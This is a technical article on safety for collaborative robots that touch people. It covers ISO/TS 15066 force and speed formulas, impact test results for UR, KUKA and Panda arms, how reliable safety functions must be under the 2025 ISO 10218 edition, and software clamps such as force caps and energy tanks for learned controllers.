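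The rule usually overestimates the mass, which makes the speed limit too low. Zanella and colleagues placed a simulated Panda at points on a 5-centimetre grid and calculated its effective mass in 20 directions at each point. Using the fixed mass reduced the permitted speed to between 56% and 90% of the average. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) calls the standard speed limit "severely conservative", partly for this reason. In some postures, however, the rule underestimates the mass and permits too high a speed.

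The body part determines how much this matters. A free hand is so much lighter than the arm that it largely determines the reduced mass, so replacing 5.54 kilograms with 2.9 raises the Panda's speed limit only from 1.39 to 1.45 metres per second. For a trapped hand, the same change raises the limit from 0.22 to 0.30 metres per second.

Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020), in *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, measured how far real forces depart from the formula. They drove a UR10e, a larger relative of the UR3e, and a KUKA LBR iiwa down onto a force gauge fixed to a table. The gauge had the stiffness that ISO specifies for the hand, and a layer of damping material imitated the back of the hand. Across 934 impacts at different heights, distances and speeds, they found that the force could more than double from one part of the workspace to another, and that it was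 highest low down and close to the robot's base.

The team fitted an equation to these results, with errors of a few per cent. For a UR10e moving at 0.2 metres per second, 14 centimetres above the level of its base, the equation gives about 400 newtons at a distance of 52 centimetres and about 185 newtons at 89 centimetres. ISO's formula, with the mass the team used, gives 212 newtons at both distances. It slightly overestimates the force at 89 centimetres, but at 52 centimetres the real force is almost twice the prediction and exceeds even the transient limit for the hand.

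Effective mass may not explain all of this. Svarny and colleagues found that a simple three-jointed model reproduced the general trend, but they point out that the robots also detect the collision and react, possibly before the force has peaked. When they made the KUKA's collision detection more sensitive, the forces fell by about 5%. The manufacturers do not publish how their controllers react, so outsiders cannot add the reaction to the model.

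Even the effective mass, which the rule takes as an input, can be hard to find. Kirschner and colleagues tested four robots and found reliable manufacturer figures for only one, the UR10e. Those figures gave an effective mass of 10.87 kilograms, but Svarny's team used about 15 kilograms for the same model. Their robot had a protective skin, which weighed only 1.8 kilograms and so accounts for less than a quarter of the difference.

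Some researchers try to reduce the effective mass instead of estimating it better. An arm with a spare joint can reach the same point in several postures, and Samarathunga and colleagues review work that selects postures or motions to lower the effective mass. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose a controller that makes the arm yield as if it were lighter. In their simulation of a three-jointed arm, halving the apparent mass cut the time for one movement from 3.86 to 2.84 seconds. The method relies on accurate force measurements, and a real arm would have to respond within the few milliseconds before the force peaks. An integrator should want impact tests before allowing the higher speed.

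A learned controller makes the effective mass harder to choose. With a fixed program, the integrator can calculate the effective mass in the few postures where contact is likely. A learned controller may reach the same point in a posture that nobody anticipated. The integrator then has to either use the highest effective mass anywhere in the permitted workspace or have the safety layer calculate the mass continuously from the joint angles. The second option allows higher speeds, but it makes the model of the arm's inertia part of the safety system.

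### When the hand cannot move away

A hand resting on a bench cannot recoil. In the model this is the same as giving it an infinite mass, so the reduced mass becomes simply the robot's mass:

v_max = F_max / √(k × m_R)

When the hand is trapped, all of the arm's kinetic energy goes into the tissue. The Panda that hit a free hand with about 200 newtons at 1 metre per second would hit a trapped one with about 645 newtons at the same speed. With the quasi-static limit of 140 newtons, the formula allows a maximum speed of 0.22 metres per second.

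Zanella and colleagues criticise the specification because it lowers the force limit for quasi-static contact but leaves the body part's mass unchanged. With a force limit of 140 newtons and a hand mass of 0.6 kilograms, the Panda's speed limit is 0.69 metres per second. At that speed it would press a trapped hand with almost 450 newtons, over three times the force limit. Kirschner and colleagues instead say that the specification models only transient contact. On either reading, an integrator who puts the quasi-static force limit into the published formula gets a speed that is dangerous for the hand.

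The error makes the permitted speed too high by a factor of √(1 + m_R / m_H), so it is largest for hands, arms and necks, which are light. For the Panda, the factor is 3.2 with a hand but only 1.07 with a back. A heavier robot increases the factor, which reaches 5.1 for a 15-kilogram robot arm and a hand.

Zanella and colleagues note that some controllers cap the arm's kinetic energy at the amount the tissue can safely store. This treats every contact as trapped, as if nobody could ever recoil. The assumption is right near a bench or a fixture, but it gives up most of the permitted speed when a Panda passes over an open space where nothing could trap a hand.

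Liu and Althoff avoided the problem in *Online Verification of Impact-Force-Limiting Control for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* by fitting one model to a free hand and another to a hand trapped between the robot and a table. They recorded 43 collisions with the free hand and 41 with the trapped one. For safety, they used only the first author's hand in the trapped tests. The fitted mass of the free hand was 0.29 kilograms, about half of ISO's value. The fitted stiffness was 5 newtons per millimetre for the free hand and 30 for the trapped one, compared with ISO's 75.

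These low stiffnesses are weak evidence against ISO's figure. Liu and Althoff explain that their method fits the slower part of the collision and covers the fast part with an error band, which extends to about 85 newtons. Their models also include damping. Their low hand mass is easier to reconcile with ISO's higher value, because ISO's value includes a deliberate margin and, in a free collision, overestimating the mass is safer than underestimating it.

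### One contact, several permitted speeds

Many robots detect a collision and pull back. If such a robot hits a hand on a bench and retreats after a tenth of a second, the contact is hard to classify. Kirschner and colleagues attribute this to the ISO specification, which defines the two types of contact in two different ways. The first definitions depend only on whether the body part can recoil. The bench stops the hand from recoiling, so the contact would be quasi-static. The later definitions also depend on duration, and under them the contact is too short to be quasi-static.

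Published interpretations of transient contact differ. Kirschner and colleagues quote a white paper from the inspection company TÜV Austria that limits it to half a second, after which the person can withdraw. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) also counts an impact on a constrained body part as transient if no clamping follows. Svarny and colleagues found that their UR10e always bounced back from the gauge, and they argue that the higher, transient limit of 280 newtons could therefore apply. At a point 80 centimetres out and 40 centimetres up, that limit would allow 0.36 metres per second, while the formula with the quasi-static limit allows 0.13 metres per second.

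Kirschner and colleagues examined the possible interpretations for this kind of contact. The table shows three that rely on the formula, applied to a Panda robot arm and a human hand with the transient limit of 280 newtons. The team measured the force at a central position in the workspace and at one 20 centimetres further out.

| Reading | Mass of hand (kg) | Mass of robot (kg) | Speed (m/s) | Force, central (N) | Force, outer (N) |
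|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: treat the hand as free | 0.6 | 5.54 | 1.29 | not tested | not tested |
| B1: treat the hand as immovable | infinite | 5.54 | 0.40 | 289 | 228 |
| B2: as B1, with posture-dependent mass | infinite | 2.9 | 0.55 | 413 | 347 |

The team did not test reading A because it expected forces above the gauge's 500-newton limit. Under two further readings, the integrator skips the formula and adjusts the speed until the measured force meets either the quasi-static limit or the transient one. The published speeds are 7 or 8% lower than those the formula gives with these constants, so the formula's speeds would have produced somewhat higher forces.

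Reading B1 worked acceptably for the Panda but not for every robot. At the central position, the KUKA arm reached 368 newtons and a Techman TM5 reached 427. The Techman result is especially surprising because the team had expected to overestimate the force by using the robot's total mass, including parts that do not move.

Using the more accurate, posture-dependent robot mass also made the Panda's result worse. ISO's rule overestimates the Panda's mass, which lowers the permitted speed and so compensates for whatever else the model leaves out. The more accurate mass removes that margin, and the arm exceeds the limit in both positions. Zanella and colleagues recommend the posture-dependent mass for both performance and safety, but these tests suggest that an integrator who adopts it should add an explicit margin, at least where a hand could be trapped.

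For a trapped hand, the tissue can store 0.13 joules before the force reaches 140 newtons, and 0.52 joules before it reaches 280. The handover arm that Mulkana and colleagues tested had a limit of 0.30 joules. If that arm hit a hand on a bench with that much energy and retreated at once, it would comply with the specification under the 280-newton limit but not under the 140-newton limit. Which limit applies depends on how the definition is read. In the tests the volunteers held out an open palm, so the difference did not matter.

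A 2020 draft of the new ISO 10218-2 moved the definitions to footnotes and gave more information on deriving contact forces by experiment. Kirschner and colleagues considered this an improvement but thought the distinction was still unclear. They recommend using "constrained" and "unconstrained" for whether the body part can move, and keeping "dynamic" and "quasi-static" for the phase of the force.

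### What the simple model is good for

The formula's main advantage is that an integrator can use it before the robot cell is built. It needs only the force limit, the stiffness and two masses, and it correctly shows what makes a contact worse. For example, halving the speed halves the force, and a heavier gripper raises the force only a little on a free hand but a good deal on a trapped one. More detailed models need data that integrators rarely have. Samarathunga and colleagues criticise simple spring models for ignoring the layers and damping of real tissue, but also find detailed finite-element simulations too slow for real-time use.

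The formula overestimates the force, which is the safe direction, when the arm's true effective mass is below ISO's figure or when the integrator assumes a body part is trapped but it is actually free to recoil. It underestimates the force, which is unsafe, when the arm works low and close to its base or when someone uses the free-hand mass for a hand that a fixture could trap. These errors can combine. In Svarny's tests near the base of the UR10e, the formula underestimated the force by almost half even with an immovable hand.

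Kirschner and colleagues' own numbers give little support to their less worrying conclusion that the formula mostly overestimates the force on the back and shoulders. They compare the measured forces with the limit of 420 newtons, but at the speeds they list, the formula predicts only about 170 to 260 newtons. If we leave out one pair of results whose speed appears to be misprinted, 14 of the 16 measured forces are higher than the formula predicts.

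The formula limits the robot's speed relative to the person, so the robot must move more slowly when a hand is moving towards it. If a worker's hand approaches at 1 metre per second, the Panda may move towards it at only 0.39 metres per second. Liu and Althoff assume that a hand can reach 2 metres per second. At that speed it would hit even a stationary Panda with about 400 newtons, which no limit on the robot's speed can prevent. Liu and Althoff treat a stationary robot as safe on the grounds that it cannot actively harm anyone, which seems reasonable.

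For trapped contacts, both Svarny's and Kirschner's teams conclude that integrators should rely on measured forces. Kirschner and colleagues propose using ready-made maps of a robot's contact force at different speeds and positions, so the integrator can start testing near the right speed. Without such a map, they needed about six trials to find a safe speed for one position and one body part, which took 0.87 hours. Testing three contact points and two body parts would take more than five hours after every change to the robot cell.

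## Testing the limits and enforcing them with safety functions

Before a robot may touch people at work, the integrator has to measure the robot's contacts and show that they stay within the biomechanical limits. Safety functions then hold the robot to the speeds and forces at which it passed. A learned controller does not weaken the safety functions, but it does weaken the evidence from the measurements, because integrators decide what to measure based on the motions they expect.

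### Listing the contacts

Before taking measurements, the integrator lists the ways the robot could touch someone. DGUV suggests considering whether a worker might reach into the work area on purpose or by reflex, lean over to watch, clear a fault or grab at a falling part, and whether the arm, tool or workpiece might bump into somebody. For each contact, the integrator notes the body region, the robot part that touches it, the direction of approach and whether the body part can recoil. In the screw handover, the list would include a gripper finger coming down on an open palm and the same finger coming down on a hand resting on a bench.

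DGUV says the layout should rule out contact with the head, and any remaining clamping should affect only the arms and hands. A trapped person also needs a way to get free, such as a switch that releases the robot's brakes.

No standard method exists for identifying which contacts to measure. ISO's *Robotics — Collaborative applications* (2023), usually known as ISO/PAS 5672, covers how to measure force and pressure in contacts the integrator has already identified, but not how to identify them. It also excludes friction and shearing, so it has no test for a blade that slides across the skin.

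### Striking an instrument instead of a hand

The measuring instrument replaces the body part. It has a contact plate on a spring about as stiff as the body region, a rubbery layer that imitates soft tissue, and sensors for force and pressure. IFA calls its version the KDMG-KOLROBOT.

DGUV lists a spring for each body region, from 10 newtons per millimetre for the abdomen to 150 for the skull. It also says that swapping springs changed the measured forces only slightly, so the 75 newton-per-millimetre spring may be enough if the robot cannot reach the head and neck. The contact model predicts a bigger effect for impacts. Replacing the 10 newton-per-millimetre spring with the 75, which is 7.5 times as stiff, should raise the peak force by a factor of 2.7. DGUV may have had sustained clamping in mind, where the robot's own force limit largely determines the result. Using the stiffer spring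 is cautious in either case.

For a test, the integrator fixes the instrument in place and lets the robot run into it. DGUV asks for at least 1,000 readings a second and a filter that removes frequencies above 100 hertz. In a clamping test, the sustained force and pressure have to meet the quasi-static limits, and any peak at the start has to meet the transient ones. In a bumping test, only the transient limits apply. If either force or pressure is too high, the robot fails and the integrator lowers its force and speed settings. If the pressure is still too high, the design has to change, for instance with a larger contact surface, padding or an elastic gripper.

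A fixed instrument overstates the force on a hand that is free to move, by a factor of about three for a Panda robot. ISO/PAS 5672 addresses this by providing for an instrument whose measuring unit can move and a technique for converting readings from a fixed one. The specification grew out of Annex N of ISO 10218-2, which covers the validation of PFL applications. *Testing pressure and force in collaborative robot applications*, by Vincent and Dossogne, describes the project as expanding the test methods in the draft annex. Annex N is informative, so an integrator may use another measurement method.

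Under DGUV's rules, force and speed limits count during the measurement only if they are safety functions. The integrator has to switch off any other limits or assume the worst the robot can do. This matters especially for learned controllers. If a controller has learned to approach hands at 0.2 metres per second but the safety function allows 0.5, the test speed is 0.5.

### Where measured speeds depart from the formula

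*Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* reports 2,250 collisions with a UR10e, a KUKA LBR iiwa and a KUKA Cybertech, a conventional industrial robot weighing about 255 kilograms. The team set up the force-measuring instrument to imitate the back of a hand and tested the robots with and without air-filled pads that soften the blow and can also trigger a stop.

The table shows the highest speeds that met the force limits when the instrument could not move. The team raised the speed in steps of 0.05 metres per second, starting at 0.20. For the UR10e, the speed formula gives 0.26 metres per second with the transient limit of 280 newtons and 0.13 with the quasi-static limit of 140 newtons. For the KUKA iiwa, it gives 0.32 and 0.16.

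| Robot and settings | Downward (m/s) | Sideways (m/s) | Forward (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UR10e, tight limits, no pads | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| UR10e, loose limits, no pads | 0.30 | 0.25 | below 0.20 |
| UR10e, loose limits, pads trigger safeguard stop | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| UR10e, loose limits, pads trigger emergency stop | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| KUKA iiwa, torque sensing, no pads | 0.25 | below 0.20 | below 0.20 |
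| KUKA iiwa, torque sensing, pads cut power at once | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Most of the UR10e's speeds are higher than the formula's. The arm usually bounced off the instrument, as in Svarny and colleagues' tests, so only the 280-newton limit applied. When it moved forward with loose limits, however, it failed even at 0.20 metres per second, although the formula would have allowed 0.26. Forward is roughly straight out from the base, and an arm gives way least along its own length. This is probably only part of the explanation, because the team calculated from the force records that the UR10e sometimes behaved as if it weighed 60 kilograms, while its effective mass based on posture was 12.5 kilograms. They suspect that the way the controller reacts also matters.

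The highest speeds came from connecting the pads to the emergency stop. The team notes that 0.5 metres per second is almost four times the 0.13 that the formula gives for clamping. But Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table*, part of the manual for the larger UR20, tells integrators not to use the emergency stop for safeguarding. With the safeguard stop, which the company provides for that purpose, the pads raised the UR10e's permitted speed by at most 0.1 metres per second. The arm reacted about equally fast with either stop, so the difference in permitted speed came from how it stopped.

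For free contact, the soft-skin tests used an instrument mounted on rails, with a moving mass of 5.3 kilograms. No robot exceeded 280 newtons at any speed tested. The formula predicts about 380 newtons for the UR10e at 0.7 metres per second, so it overestimated the force in this case. The pads lowered the peak force by 40 to 46%, whether or not they also triggered a stop. When the instrument could not move, the Cybertech exceeded 500 newtons in one direction at speeds above 0.30 metres per second, even though its pads triggered a stop.

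The team also extended the formula to include the energy a pad absorbs. They estimate that a fully compressed pad stores 0.38 joules in addition to what the hand absorbs, which raises the UR10e's calculated speed from 0.26 to 0.35 metres per second. They find the extended formula more accurate overall, but it would have allowed an unsafe speed for the UR10e with loose limits and pads that only cushioned the impact. In that setup, the arm passed at 0.30 metres per second downward, 0.25 sideways and less than 0.20 forward.

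### How reliable a safety function has to be

A speed limit set by measurement protects people only if a safety function enforces it. ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions by how often they are likely to fail dangerously, meaning in a way that leaves them unable to act when needed. Performance level d (PL d) requires an average of 10⁻⁷ to just under 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, or about one every 114 to 1,140 years of continuous running. PL b allows about one every 11 to 38 years.

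The standard also sorts the hardware into categories. Categories B and 1 have a single channel, so one fault can disable the function. Category 2 adds regular automatic tests. In Category 3, no single fault may disable the function, and in Category 4, neither may a build-up of undetected faults. Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ* describes the company's Category 3 design as two independent channels that monitor each other.

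The 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1 generally required PL d with Category 3, which calls for redundancy, for safety functions. According to KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, the 2025 edition also accepts a function without that redundancy if it has fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or one in about 260 years. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025) point out in *New standards for industrial robots* that this makes Category 2 hardware possible.

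An article in ELE Times welcomes the change, arguing that systematic failures are more of a concern than random hardware faults in complex technology. A wrongly set contact limit is a systematic failure. If the integrator enters 0.5 metres per second for a tool that is safe only up to 0.2, both channels will use the same wrong limit and enforce it reliably.

Annex C of Part 2 sets out which safety functions an application needs. According to Mitsubishi Electric, the annex classifies each function as required, optional or conditional. IBF Solutions says it also gives each one a default performance level, replacing the old blanket requirement. The annex is normative, although IBF Solutions calls it informative. Part 1 has its own Annex C for the robot. Universal Robots counts 15 defined safety functions in the new Part 1, compared with four in the old one.

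In May 2026, Universal Robots' current robots were all still certified to the 2011 edition by the inspection company TÜV Rheinland. Universal Robots planned to have certificates for the 2025 edition by January 2027. Robots already sold can receive the new software, but that does not make them compliant with the 2025 edition.

### Class I and Class II robots

The 2025 edition of Part 1 lets weak, slow robots have less reliable safety functions. As Ferraro and colleagues explain, a Class I robot has moving parts of at most 10 kilograms, a top speed of at most 250 millimetres per second and a maximum force of at most 50 newtons. Class I robots need only PL b. All other robots are Class II and need PL d with Category 3 or one of the alternatives.

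A robot has to meet the Class I thresholds without relying on safety functions. An arm that can move faster than 250 millimetres per second remains in Class II even if its software holds it to that speed. The UR3e in the handover tests is in Class II, since its shield allowed about 0.8 metres per second. The rule seems right, because the lower reliability allowed in Class I is acceptable only if the robot can do little harm when a safety function fails.

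Class I robots can still hurt people. Most volunteers in the Mainz study felt pain at the jaw muscle at well under 50 newtons, although 50 newtons is below all of ISO's force limits and, according to Ferraro and colleagues, below the study's pain limits for every part of the body. Ferraro's team also calculates that 50 newtons over half a square centimetre gives 100 newtons per square centimetre, just under ISO's lowest pressure limit. The Magdeburg team later measured lower pain thresholds at the palm and the jaw muscle.

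The classification also applies to the robot without its tool. If a Class I robot pushes a tip of 0.1 square centimetres into a palm with 50 newtons, the average pressure is 500 newtons per square centimetre, nearly twice the quasi-static limit. The integrator may need a higher performance level here than the robot provides. Ferraro and colleagues show that adding a better component does not always raise the level. If a protective stop depends on both a PL b robot and a PL c gripper, the combination reaches PL b at best. The integrator then has to improve the robot's own safety function, add an independent one or choose another robot.

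### The safety functions of one robot arm

The UR20's safety functions are typical of a modern arm built for contact with people. Universal Robots rates each one at PL d, Category 3, with fewer than 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. The table shows the six that matter most for contact. The tool centre point is the tool's working point, and the integrator enters its position.

| Function | What it limits | What happens at the limit | Tolerance |
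|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Speed of the tool centre point and elbow | The robot stops | 50 mm/s |
| Force | Force at the tool centre point and elbow | The joints limit their torque, and the robot stops if necessary | 25 N |
| Momentum | Momentum of the whole robot | The robot stops | 3 kg m/s |
| Power | Mechanical work done by the joints | The robot limits current and torque but keeps its speed | 10 W |
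| Stopping time | Time the robot would need to stop | The robot slows down or stops | 50 ms |
| Stopping distance | Distance the robot would need to stop | The robot slows down or stops | 40 mm |

Despite its name, the force limit does little to reduce the force of an impact, as the soft-skin results show. Universal Robots' *Configurable Safety Functions* explains that it applies to clamping. The tighter of the two UR10e settings had a force limit of 120 newtons, but at 0.35 metres per second the arm still struck the fixed instrument with more than 280. The same settings allowed a tool speed of 0.75 metres per second, more than twice the speed at which the arm passed the test. An integrator who sets the force limit to 140 newtons therefore can't assume that a trapped hand is safe, because the limit does little about the force in the first few milliseconds of contact.

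Universal Robots recommends the momentum limit for impacts, but its tolerance is too large for it to be much use near a hand. The tolerance is 3 kilogram-metres per second, which is the entire momentum of a 15-kilogram mass moving at 0.2 metres per second. The speed limit is more useful, though its tolerance also matters. If an arm with a limit of 250 millimetres per second reaches 300, the impact force rises by a fifth. A careful integrator therefore measures the impact force at the limit plus the tolerance.

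The stopping functions continuously calculate whether the robot could stop within the permitted time and distance, and slow it down if it could not. This helps when a person is close to a fixture, because an arm that needs 30 centimetres to stop can still crush a hand after detecting contact.

These limits depend on the numbers that someone enters. Universal Robots makes the integrator responsible for choosing the safety settings of its UR5e and for ensuring that the user does not change them. The contents list of its *UR20 User Manual* (2024) includes a separate password for the safety settings and a procedure for applying changes. Both parts of the 2025 standard have clauses on setting these parameters, as BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) shows for Part 1. A learned controller should have no access to the settings, because it could then raise its own speed limit.

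### Stopping the robot or limiting the command

Suppose the UR20's speed limit is 0.25 metres per second and a learned controller commands 0.40. According to Universal Robots, the speed function stops the robot rather than reducing the command to 0.25. This seldom matters with a fixed program, because the programmer picks speeds below the limit. A learned controller might exceed the limit many times in a shift, stopping work each time.

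The integrator can prevent most of these stops with a clamp in ordinary software that limits requested speeds to, say, 0.20 metres per second, which leaves some room for overshoot. If the clamp fails, the safety function still protects the worker. Only the safety function has a performance level, so under DGUV's rule the integrator has to measure the contact force at 0.25 metres per second, with the clamp switched off.

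A safety function can also limit a command without stopping the robot. The UR20's power function reduces motor current while the arm keeps moving, its force function limits joint torque, and its stopping functions reduce speed. Universal Robots rates all of these at PL d. They earn that rating because the manufacturer developed them to the standard and an inspection body assessed them. An integrator could in principle have a speed clamp assessed in the same way, but the UR20's rated response for tool speed is to stop.

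The distinction also affects how to interpret the soft-skin results. When a UR20 exceeds its force limit, it backs off to its previous position. Universal Robots says the standard controller does this and it is not part of the safety function. The UR10e's bounce in the collision tests looks like the same behaviour. The team could apply the 280-newton limit instead of the 140-newton one only because of that bounce. On a strict reading of DGUV's rule, an integrator cannot rely on the back-off, so the UR10e's higher speeds would need further tests with it disabled.

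### What a learned controller changes

Safety functions compare the arm's measured position, speed and torque with fixed limits. They work the same way whether a command comes from a fixed program, a neural network or a software fault. If a UR20 has a speed limit of 0.25 metres per second, even a badly trained controller cannot move the tool centre point much faster than that for long.

A learned controller may, however, trigger the safety functions more often. A dangerous failure of a safety function hurts someone only if the robot also breaks a limit before anyone notices the failure. This is very unlikely with a fixed program that stays well inside its limits, but almost certain with a controller that reaches them every hour. A clamp in front of the safety function therefore adds some protection, even though it does not count in the assessment.

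The list of contacts is the weaker part. An integrator who measures a downward contact at 0.30 metres per second learns little about a forward one, as the UR10e measurements showed. The controller may also bring the arm to head height or over a fixture where it could trap a hand. Position limits can prevent both, so the integrator can use a safety function to enforce the assumption that neither happens.

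Held objects are harder to deal with, because most safety functions take no account of what is in the gripper. An object can make a permitted speed unsafe in several ways:

- **Weight.** A heavy workpiece raises the robot's effective mass. DGUV considers large, angular and heavy workpieces unsuitable for PFL.
- **Length.** Suppose the wrist turns at one radian per second with the tool centre point 15 centimetres from the axis. The tool centre point moves at 0.15 metres per second, but the far end of a 60-centimetre rod moves at 0.60. The speed function doesn't monitor the end of the rod unless the integrator has entered its position.
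- **Edges.** If the controller puts down a blunt part and picks up a screwdriver, a Panda's permitted speed near a free palm can fall by four-fifths, and no safety function registers the change.

The 2025 edition of Part 1 partly solves the weight problem by treating the payload's mass and centre of gravity as safety parameters, according to Universal Robots. The integrator is still responsible for shape. A dangerous tool can also remain dangerous after a safeguard stop. On the UR20, the stop leaves the tool's electrical signals unaffected, so a spinning blade could keep spinning.

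BSI's edition of Part 2 defines a robot application to include the workpieces and the task program. This definition suits an arm that hands over one type of screw, but it is hard to apply to a robot that uses a vision-language-action model to pick up whatever a worker names, because the integrator can't say in advance what the workpieces are.

### Testing motions that nobody has listed

The most direct response is to test the worst case the safety functions allow. The integrator assumes that the robot may touch any reachable body region from any direction at the full permitted speed, and lowers the limit until the worst contact passes. For the UR10e with loose limits and no pads, this means less than 0.20 metres per second in every direction, although the arm passed at 0.30 when moving downward. Its permitted downward speed therefore falls by at least a third because nobody can predict which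 way it will move.

Worst-case testing is also slow. At the pace of Kirschner and colleagues' trials, testing 60 positions for two body parts would take over 100 hours. Checking a single speed at each position would be faster, but the highest force could still occur between two of the tested positions.

Collision-force maps can show where to test. With Svarny and colleagues' map of the UR10e, for example, an integrator could concentrate the tests low down and near the base, or keep the arm out of that area. However, the map covers only downward impacts. The soft-skin study found that direction, stop settings and padding all change the force, so a map for a learned controller would have to cover several directions and would be valid for only one combination of stop settings and padding.

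A detailed map is also hard to enforce. The UR20 has two sets of safety limits, normal and reduced, and can switch between them when the arm crosses a boundary in space, which is enough for a fast zone and a slow zone. If the map gives a different speed for every 10 centimetres, ordinary software has to apply it, and the safety function can enforce only the highest speed in each zone.

Automated search can find contacts that the integrator missed. In *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces*, Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021) put a simulated person into a model of the robot cell and rewarded it for making dangerous contact. At each step, the simulated person could walk, turn and bend in 36 combinations, and the program checked whether the person's arms could reach the robot. Eight steps allow nearly three trillion sequences, so the search concentrated on those that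 had come close to a contact above the force limits.

The team tested the search method on six simulated cells, each with a flaw designed by people who had not worked on the method. In one cell, the robot slowed down outside its enclosure to make any collision harmless, but the speed limit did not account for the heavy workpiece it was carrying. The search found this flaw after about 25 attempts on average, compared with 71 for random movements. Across all six cells, the search missed the flaw in one of 60 runs, while random movements missed it in seven.

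Huck and colleagues suggest that their search method would suit robots with components such as neural networks, because it needs no knowledge of how the robot works inside. But they assumed that the robot always reacts the same way to a given human action. With a learned controller, the search would also have to vary the objects, lighting and instructions, which would make it much larger. They also acknowledge that a search that finds nothing doesn't prove the cell is safe. The search is most useful for adding contacts to the list before the integrator starts measuring.

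The integrator can reduce both the hazard and the amount of testing by restricting the robot's tools and objects. The integrator can use a gripper with broad, rounded fingers, keep sharp tools out of reach, or give them holders that cover the edge until the tool meets the workpiece. If the gripper can lift no more than one kilogram, measurements with a one-kilogram object also cover every lighter object of similar size and shape. Soft pads on the arm also help, whatever the controller does, but they don't cover the corner of a metal part sticking out of the gripper.

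These restrictions take away some of the flexibility that makes a learned controller attractive, but they mean the measurements can stay valid after retraining. If the tests covered the worst contact that the safety functions and the permitted objects allow, a retrained controller can't produce a worse one, and the integrator only needs to check that the settings and the objects have not changed. Retraining puts most of the results out of date if the integrator measured only the old controller's motions.

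## Safety layers that clamp a learned controller's requests

The clamps that an integrator can put in front of the safety functions differ in how much information they need. The simplest needs only the requested speed, while the most elaborate need a model of the arm, the worker's position and a map of every surface that could trap a hand. The extra information lets the robot move faster, but the protection then depends on that information being right.

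### Scaling the speed

A speed clamp has to scale the whole velocity vector, not cap each axis separately. Suppose the limit is 0.25 metres per second and the controller requests 0.40 along one axis and 0.10 along a perpendicular axis. Capping each axis at the limit gives 0.25 and 0.10, so the arm still moves too fast, at 0.27 metres per second, and its direction is about eight degrees from the one requested.

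If the controller outputs target positions, the clamp limits speed by limiting the distance from one target to the next. This doesn't limit force when something blocks the arm. Suppose a person's palm stops the gripper while the targets keep advancing by 5 millimetres each. After ten targets, the latest one is 5 centimetres beyond the skin, and the servo has pushed harder with each target, although none of them broke the speed limit. The clamp therefore also has to limit how far a target may be from the arm's actual position.

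### Saturating the force

Limiting the distance between the target position and the arm also limits the force, because the servo behaves like a spring. At a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, a target within 3 centimetres of the arm produces a push of at most about 30 newtons. The cap is hard to choose because the arm needs a high one to move quickly through the air and a low one when it touches something.

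Stranghöner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025), in *SHaRe-RL*, made the cap shrink on contact. They used it on a UR3e that was learning to plug in industrial connectors with a clearance of 0.2 to 0.4 millimetres. The input is the contact force F, measured at the wrist, and the rule for each axis is:

F_cap = F_max × [a + (1 − a) × exp(−F / θ)]

F_max is the cap in free space, a is the smallest fraction of F_max that the cap can shrink to, and θ sets how quickly it shrinks. The team set F_max to 30 newtons and chose the curve so that the cap equals 5 newtons when the measured force is 5 newtons, so a controller that keeps pushing should settle at that force.

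The force settles only if the cap does not overcorrect. The team's analysis assumes rigid contact, in which each commanded force appears as the measured force one step later. With a = 0.12, an error of 1 newton becomes 0.82 newtons in the opposite direction at the next step, so the error dies out. With a = 0.10, it becomes 1.04 newtons in the opposite direction and continues to grow, so the force keeps swinging above and below the target.

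The clamp worked well against sustained pushing. In 20 tests, the team commanded 20 newtons against a rigid stop, and the measured force settled to within 1 newton of the target after 0.3 seconds on average. The clamp also interfered less with the task than a fixed cap did. People steering the robot completed all insertions with the clamp, taking 4.5 seconds on average, and 90% with a fixed cap, taking 5.2 seconds.

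Stranghöner and colleagues also conclude that the cap reduces the energy of an impact, but the collision test is weak evidence for this. The force of a hard impact peaks within milliseconds, but the cap shrinks only after the sensor registers the contact. By then the arm's momentum has delivered the first blow. Because the sensor is in the wrist, it also cannot register the robot's elbow pressing on someone's shoulder.

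### Spending from an energy tank

An energy tank is an energy budget that the clamp tracks in software. At each step, the clamp multiplies force by velocity and by the length of the step to find how much energy the motors are giving the arm, and subtracts it from the budget. When the motors brake the arm, the clamp adds the energy back. If a command would take the budget below a set minimum, the clamp scales the command down.

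The arm can gain only the energy that the tank loses. If the arm starts at rest and the tank starts with 1.6 joules above its minimum, the arm's kinetic energy cannot exceed 1.6 joules unless somebody pushes the arm. The calculation does not use the arm's mass, so the clamp needs no model of the arm's inertia.

*Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* describes a simulation of this method on a KUKA arm, with energy limits of 1.6 joules near a person's chest and 2.5 joules near the shoulders. The arm sometimes moved faster than ISO's speed formula allows while staying within the energy limit, which the paper takes as evidence that the formula is too cautious. However, the comparison is uneven because the speed limits, 0.29 and 0.37 metres per second, were calculated from the quasi-static force limits, while the energy limits match the transient force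 limits, which are twice as high. Using the transient limits for both would double the speed limits.

Late in the movement in the same simulation, the arm had to go slower than the speed limit because its posture and the motion of its other joints had already brought it to the energy limit. A clamp on the tool's speed alone would have let the arm exceed the energy limit.

A person who pushes the arm adds energy that did not come from the tank. The framework deducts this energy from the balance and, once the balance reaches its minimum, brakes the arm to remove the excess. This requires measuring the push.

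Huang, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness*, put a tank over learned controllers on a real Panda, which slid a peg through a 3D-printed maze. Their clamp multiplies each command by a factor s:

s = min(1, P_max / p, E / (p × Δt))

Here p is the power of the requested command, P_max is the power limit, E is the energy left in the tank and Δt is the length of a control step. One controller chose a new velocity at every step, and the other planned a smooth path.

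With the clamp on, the power still exceeded its limit 3.1% of the time with the stepwise controller and 2.3% with the path planner. This is probably because the clamp scales the power of the commanded force, while the team measured overloads from the actual force at the wrist, which friction and small impacts can raise.

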